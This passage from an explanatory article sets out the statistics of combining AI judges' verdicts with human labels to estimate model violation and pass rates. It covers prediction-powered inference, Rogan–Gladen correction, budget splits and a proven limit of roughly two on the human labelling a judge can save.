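These numbers are rough because the sample contains only 48 violations, but the differences are large. OpenAI Moderation, whose uncorrected rate was the closest to the truth, would save almost no human labelling. Agreement with the reference labels is an equally poor guide to how much labelling a judge saves. If 5% of responses are violations and a program flags 5% of responses at random, it agrees with the reference labels 90.5% of the time and reports the right rate on average, but it saves no labelling because its verdicts are uncorrelated with the labels. Dorner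 and colleagues prove that such a case exists for any agreement rate of at least 50% and below 100%.

### Dividing a budget between people and the judge

Verdicts are cheap but not free, so an evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide how many to buy. If the judge labels N responses, including the m that people also label, the variance becomes

variance = V(human) × [(1 − ρ²)/m + ρ²/N].

Human labels reduce the first term and verdicts reduce the second. Minimizing the variance for a given total cost gives the best ratio of human labels to judged responses:

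m / N = √[(1 − ρ²) × c_judge / (ρ² × c_human)],

where c_judge and c_human are the costs of one verdict and one human label. The ratio depends on the square root of the prices, so a judge that becomes 100 times cheaper should label only 10 times as many responses for each human label.

With this split, the cost of reaching a given precision falls by the following amounts compared with using human labels alone:

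| Cost of a human label relative to a verdict | 20% violations | 1% violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 times | 15% | 3% |
| 100 times | 33% | 18% |
| 1,000 times | 40% | 25% |
| Verdicts are free | 43% | 27% |

Once a human label costs 1,000 times as much as a judge's verdict, making the judge cheaper saves little, and paying more for a better judge often makes sense. The judge is worth using only if a human label costs at least about 7 times as much as a verdict in the first example, or 13 times in the second.

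In the example with 20% violations, reaching a standard error of 1.5 points with human labels alone would require 711 responses, or about $4,270 at $6 each. With a judge that costs 0.6 cents a call, the cheapest combination is about 420 human labels and 11,400 verdicts, for a total of $2,570, including $69 for the verdicts.

Setting up the judge might cost $1,800, for 150 extra labels to tune its prompt and 15 hours of staff time at $60 an hour. That would cancel out the $1,700 saving for an evaluator who tests only one model, but an evaluator who tests ten models with the same judge would save about $15,000, even with new human labels for each model.

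The evaluator also has to generate every response the judge labels. This costs little for a short chatbot answer, but an AI agent may use a lot of compute on one task. If each run cost $2, the judge would reduce the total cost in this example by less than 4%, because the larger sample it labels would require many more runs.

Landesberg and Narayan also derive a square-root rule for dividing a budget, and they report a much bigger saving. Their method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost. The expensive labels in that experiment came from GPT-5 rather than people, and cost 16 times as much as the judge's.

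The 14-fold figure compares the method's cost with that of having GPT-5 label every response from five systems. It is consistent with a cheap judge scoring every response and GPT-5 labelling 5% of one system's responses. Most of the saving therefore comes from labelling a sample instead of everything, and from using one system's labels for all five. An evaluator without a judge could also get much of the saving from sampling by labelling fewer responses. Reusing one system's labels depends on the judge's errors staying the same across systems, and they didn't for one system that Landesberg and Narayan had deliberately made unhelpful.

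Their results also confirm that extra verdicts from the judge soon stop helping. When GPT-5 had labelled 5% of the responses, about 90% of the variance came from uncertainty about how the judge's scores related to GPT-5's labels, and more verdicts would not reduce that uncertainty.

### Planning the number of human reviews

Kim's method uses the same idea to plan a study. The evaluator first works out how many human ratings the study would need without a judge, then uses ρ² to find how many it needs with one. Like PPI, Kim's estimator stays valid even if the judge predicts human ratings poorly, because the evaluator controls which responses people review.

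Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives

human reviews = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N),

where n* is the number of human ratings that would be enough on their own. As N grows, the answer approaches a floor of n* × (1 − ρ²), and no number of verdicts can reduce it further.

| Ratings needed without a judge | ρ² | Reviews if N is twice that number | Reviews if N is four times that number | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
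| 100 | 0.1 | 95 | 92 | 90 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 33 | 25 | 20 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 92 | 73 | 60 |

Values of 0.7 or 0.8 are hard to reach with yes-or-no verdicts. When half of the responses are positive, a judge that is equally accurate on positives and negatives needs to be right about 92% of the time to reach 0.7. When 1% of responses are violations and the judge catches 90% of them, its false-alarm rate can't be higher than about 0.25% if it is to reach 0.7.

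Kim also considers having people review more of the responses on which the judge is less reliable. An earlier study of empathic communication found that agreement between experts and language models, measured by a weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. In Kim's example, there are two groups of 500 ratings, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, the best plan is for people to review 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total.

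Kim contrasts the best plan with one that needs 195 reviews because it concentrates on the group where the judge is already reliable. The obvious alternative, reviewing the same share of each group, would take only about 101, so the best plan needs 7% fewer reviews. Across the cases Kim tried, the best plan saved at most 12.9% over equal shares, and barely more than 2% when the two values of ρ² were 0.6 and 0.3.

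The main risk is overestimating ρ² from a small pilot. Suppose the pilot estimate is 0.7, and the evaluator collects 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge verdicts to match the precision of 200 human ratings. If the true value is 0.5, the result is only as precise as 126 human ratings. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or checking a plausible range. The method also treats the human rating as correct and assumes one rater per response, so it doesn't account for human annotators' errors and disagreements.

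### When Rogan–Gladen beats human labels alone

These savings assume PPI++ at its best weight. Rogan–Gladen, as shown earlier, can be less precise than the human labels alone.

Lee and colleagues work out when this happens for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q. With unlimited verdicts and a random trusted sample of m responses, the variance of Rogan–Gladen simplifies to

variance = q(1 − q) / [(2q − 1)² × m].

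This doesn't depend on the true rate θ. The variance of the human labels alone, θ(1 − θ)/m, does, and it becomes very small when θ is close to 0 or 1. Rogan–Gladen is therefore at least as precise only if

θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)².

If both error rates are 5%, the right-hand side is 0.059, and the true rate has to be between about 6% and 94%. If both are 1%, the range widens to about 1% to 99%. These ranges apply to large samples, and Lee and colleagues' guarantee for small samples requires the true rate to be further from 0% and 100%.

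Outside the range, Rogan–Gladen can need far more human labels than an estimate that ignores the judge. With judge error rates of 5% and a true violation rate of 1%, it would need about six times as many, while PPI++ would need about 14% fewer. At a true rate of 50%, both methods save a lot of labelling. An estimate that ignored the judge would need 4.3 times as many human labels as Rogan–Gladen and 5.3 times as many as PPI++.

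### A limit of two for the strongest models

Evaluators most want to save expert labour when a new model is better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that in this situation, a judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

When the trusted sample is random, the labels are yes-or-no and nothing more is known about the judge, no unbiased method can do better than PPI++ at its best weight. Each human label used with the judge can therefore be worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) human labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels. If the judge agrees with the human labels at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model passes, then ρ² is at most one half and each human label is worth at most two.

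The condition means that the judge is no better than the model. For example, when a judge grades answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, its agreement rate equals its accuracy on those questions.

In their proof, Dorner and colleagues write ρ² as a function of the agreement rate, the judge's specificity, and the gap between the agreement rate and the pass rate. They then check every point where the function could reach its maximum. Counting the judge's mistakes gives a more intuitive explanation.

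Suppose a model passes 900 of 1,000 tasks and the judge makes 100 mistakes, the same as the number of failures. For every failure the judge catches, it must also wrongly reject one good response to make 100 mistakes in total, so its rejections are right only half the time. At best, the judge rejects all 100 failures along with 100 good responses, and all 800 of its approvals are correct. In this best case, ρ² is 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. If the judge made more mistakes, its rejections would be right less than half the time.

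The same argument applies to violation rates, with harmless responses in place of passes. The limit holds whenever the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are violations, which can easily happen even if the judge is much more capable than the model. In the example with 1% violations, the judge agrees with the reference 97.9% of the time, so it makes about twice as many mistakes as there are violations, and the limit applies. If a model violates the policy in 0.1% of responses, the limit applies unless the judge agrees with the reference more than 99.9% of the time.

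The saving is even smaller when the model being evaluated gets right everything the judge does and more, which is the situation that reversed the ranking of models earlier. Dorner and colleagues prove that each human label combined with the judge's labels is then worth at most 1.125 human labels used alone. For a judge with an accuracy of 80%, the maximum is about 1.01, so the judge saves almost no human labelling.

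### Tests on real models

Dorner and colleagues calculated the most human labelling a judge could save on MMLU, using the answers of leading 2024 models in place of the answer key. When combined with a judge's labels, each human label was worth less than two human labels used alone, and often far less, except when those models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The value stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model.

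The MT-Bench analysis compared GPT-4's preferences with the majority vote of human experts, leaving out ties. With GPT-4 as the judge, each human label was worth nearly two labels used without a judge for some of the six models, but never a full two. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, each label was worth less than two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

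Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects made little difference. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the value stayed below two in every subject. When those models judged GPT-4, it exceeded two in 6 subjects with one judge and in 1 subject with the other.

A judge that reports its confidence gives the evaluator more information than one that only answers yes or no. Using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer consistently raised the saving, to slightly above a factor of two when the model being evaluated was Llama 3 70B. The saving stayed below a factor of two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge. Dorner and colleagues also prove a version of the limit for confidence scores.

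The judges in these tests are now old, but the theorem applies equally to current ones because it depends only on how many mistakes a judge makes relative to the number of failures. Earlier results with PPI are consistent with the theorem. According to Dorner and colleagues, PPI rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50% and never doubled it.

The theorem also covers human annotators. If an evaluator uses crowd workers for cheap labels and experts for reference labels, and the crowd's majority vote is wrong more often than the model fails, the crowd's labels can't reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

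### Getting past the limit

The theorem assumes that people label a random sample. Sampling by the judge's verdict can do better when violations are rare. In the example with 1% violations, dividing labels optimally between flagged and cleared responses would in theory raise the value of each human label from 1.38 to about 5. In practice, the evaluator would need more labels than this theory implies, to allow for violations the judge misses.

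Reusing labels from older models, as Jain and colleagues did, can also get past the limit, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same.

The most dependable way to exceed the limit is to use a judge that makes far fewer mistakes than the model. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is at most 1, each human label is worth at most 2/ε labels used without a judge. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, Llama Guard 3 made 23 mistakes on responses with 48 violations, so each human label could be worth at most about 4.2 and was actually worth 2.7.

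A judge can be this accurate without being more capable than the model if checking an answer is easier than producing it, as is often the case when the judge has a reference answer. In the legal benchmark *Beyond Case Law*, the judge had official answers and misjudged 11.7% of GPT-4o's responses, while human raters marked 28% of them as failures. Based on the published error rates, each human label combined with this judge would be worth about 2.3 human labels without it, which would save 57% of the labels.

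However, the saving shrinks as models improve, even if the judge stays equally accurate. This table shows the effect for a judge whose error rates are both 5%.

| True pass rate | Failures per 1,000 responses | Judge's mistakes per 1,000 responses | Value of each human label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 400 | 50 | 5.1 |
| 80% | 200 | 50 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 50 | 50 | 1.8 |
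| 99% | 10 | 50 | 1.2 |

At a pass rate of 60%, the judge saves about 80% of the human labels. At 95%, the judge makes as many mistakes as the model has failures, and the factor-of-two limit applies again. Using harder tasks in place of those that nearly every model passes can restore the saving, provided the harder tasks also have reference answers that let the judge grade them just as accurately.
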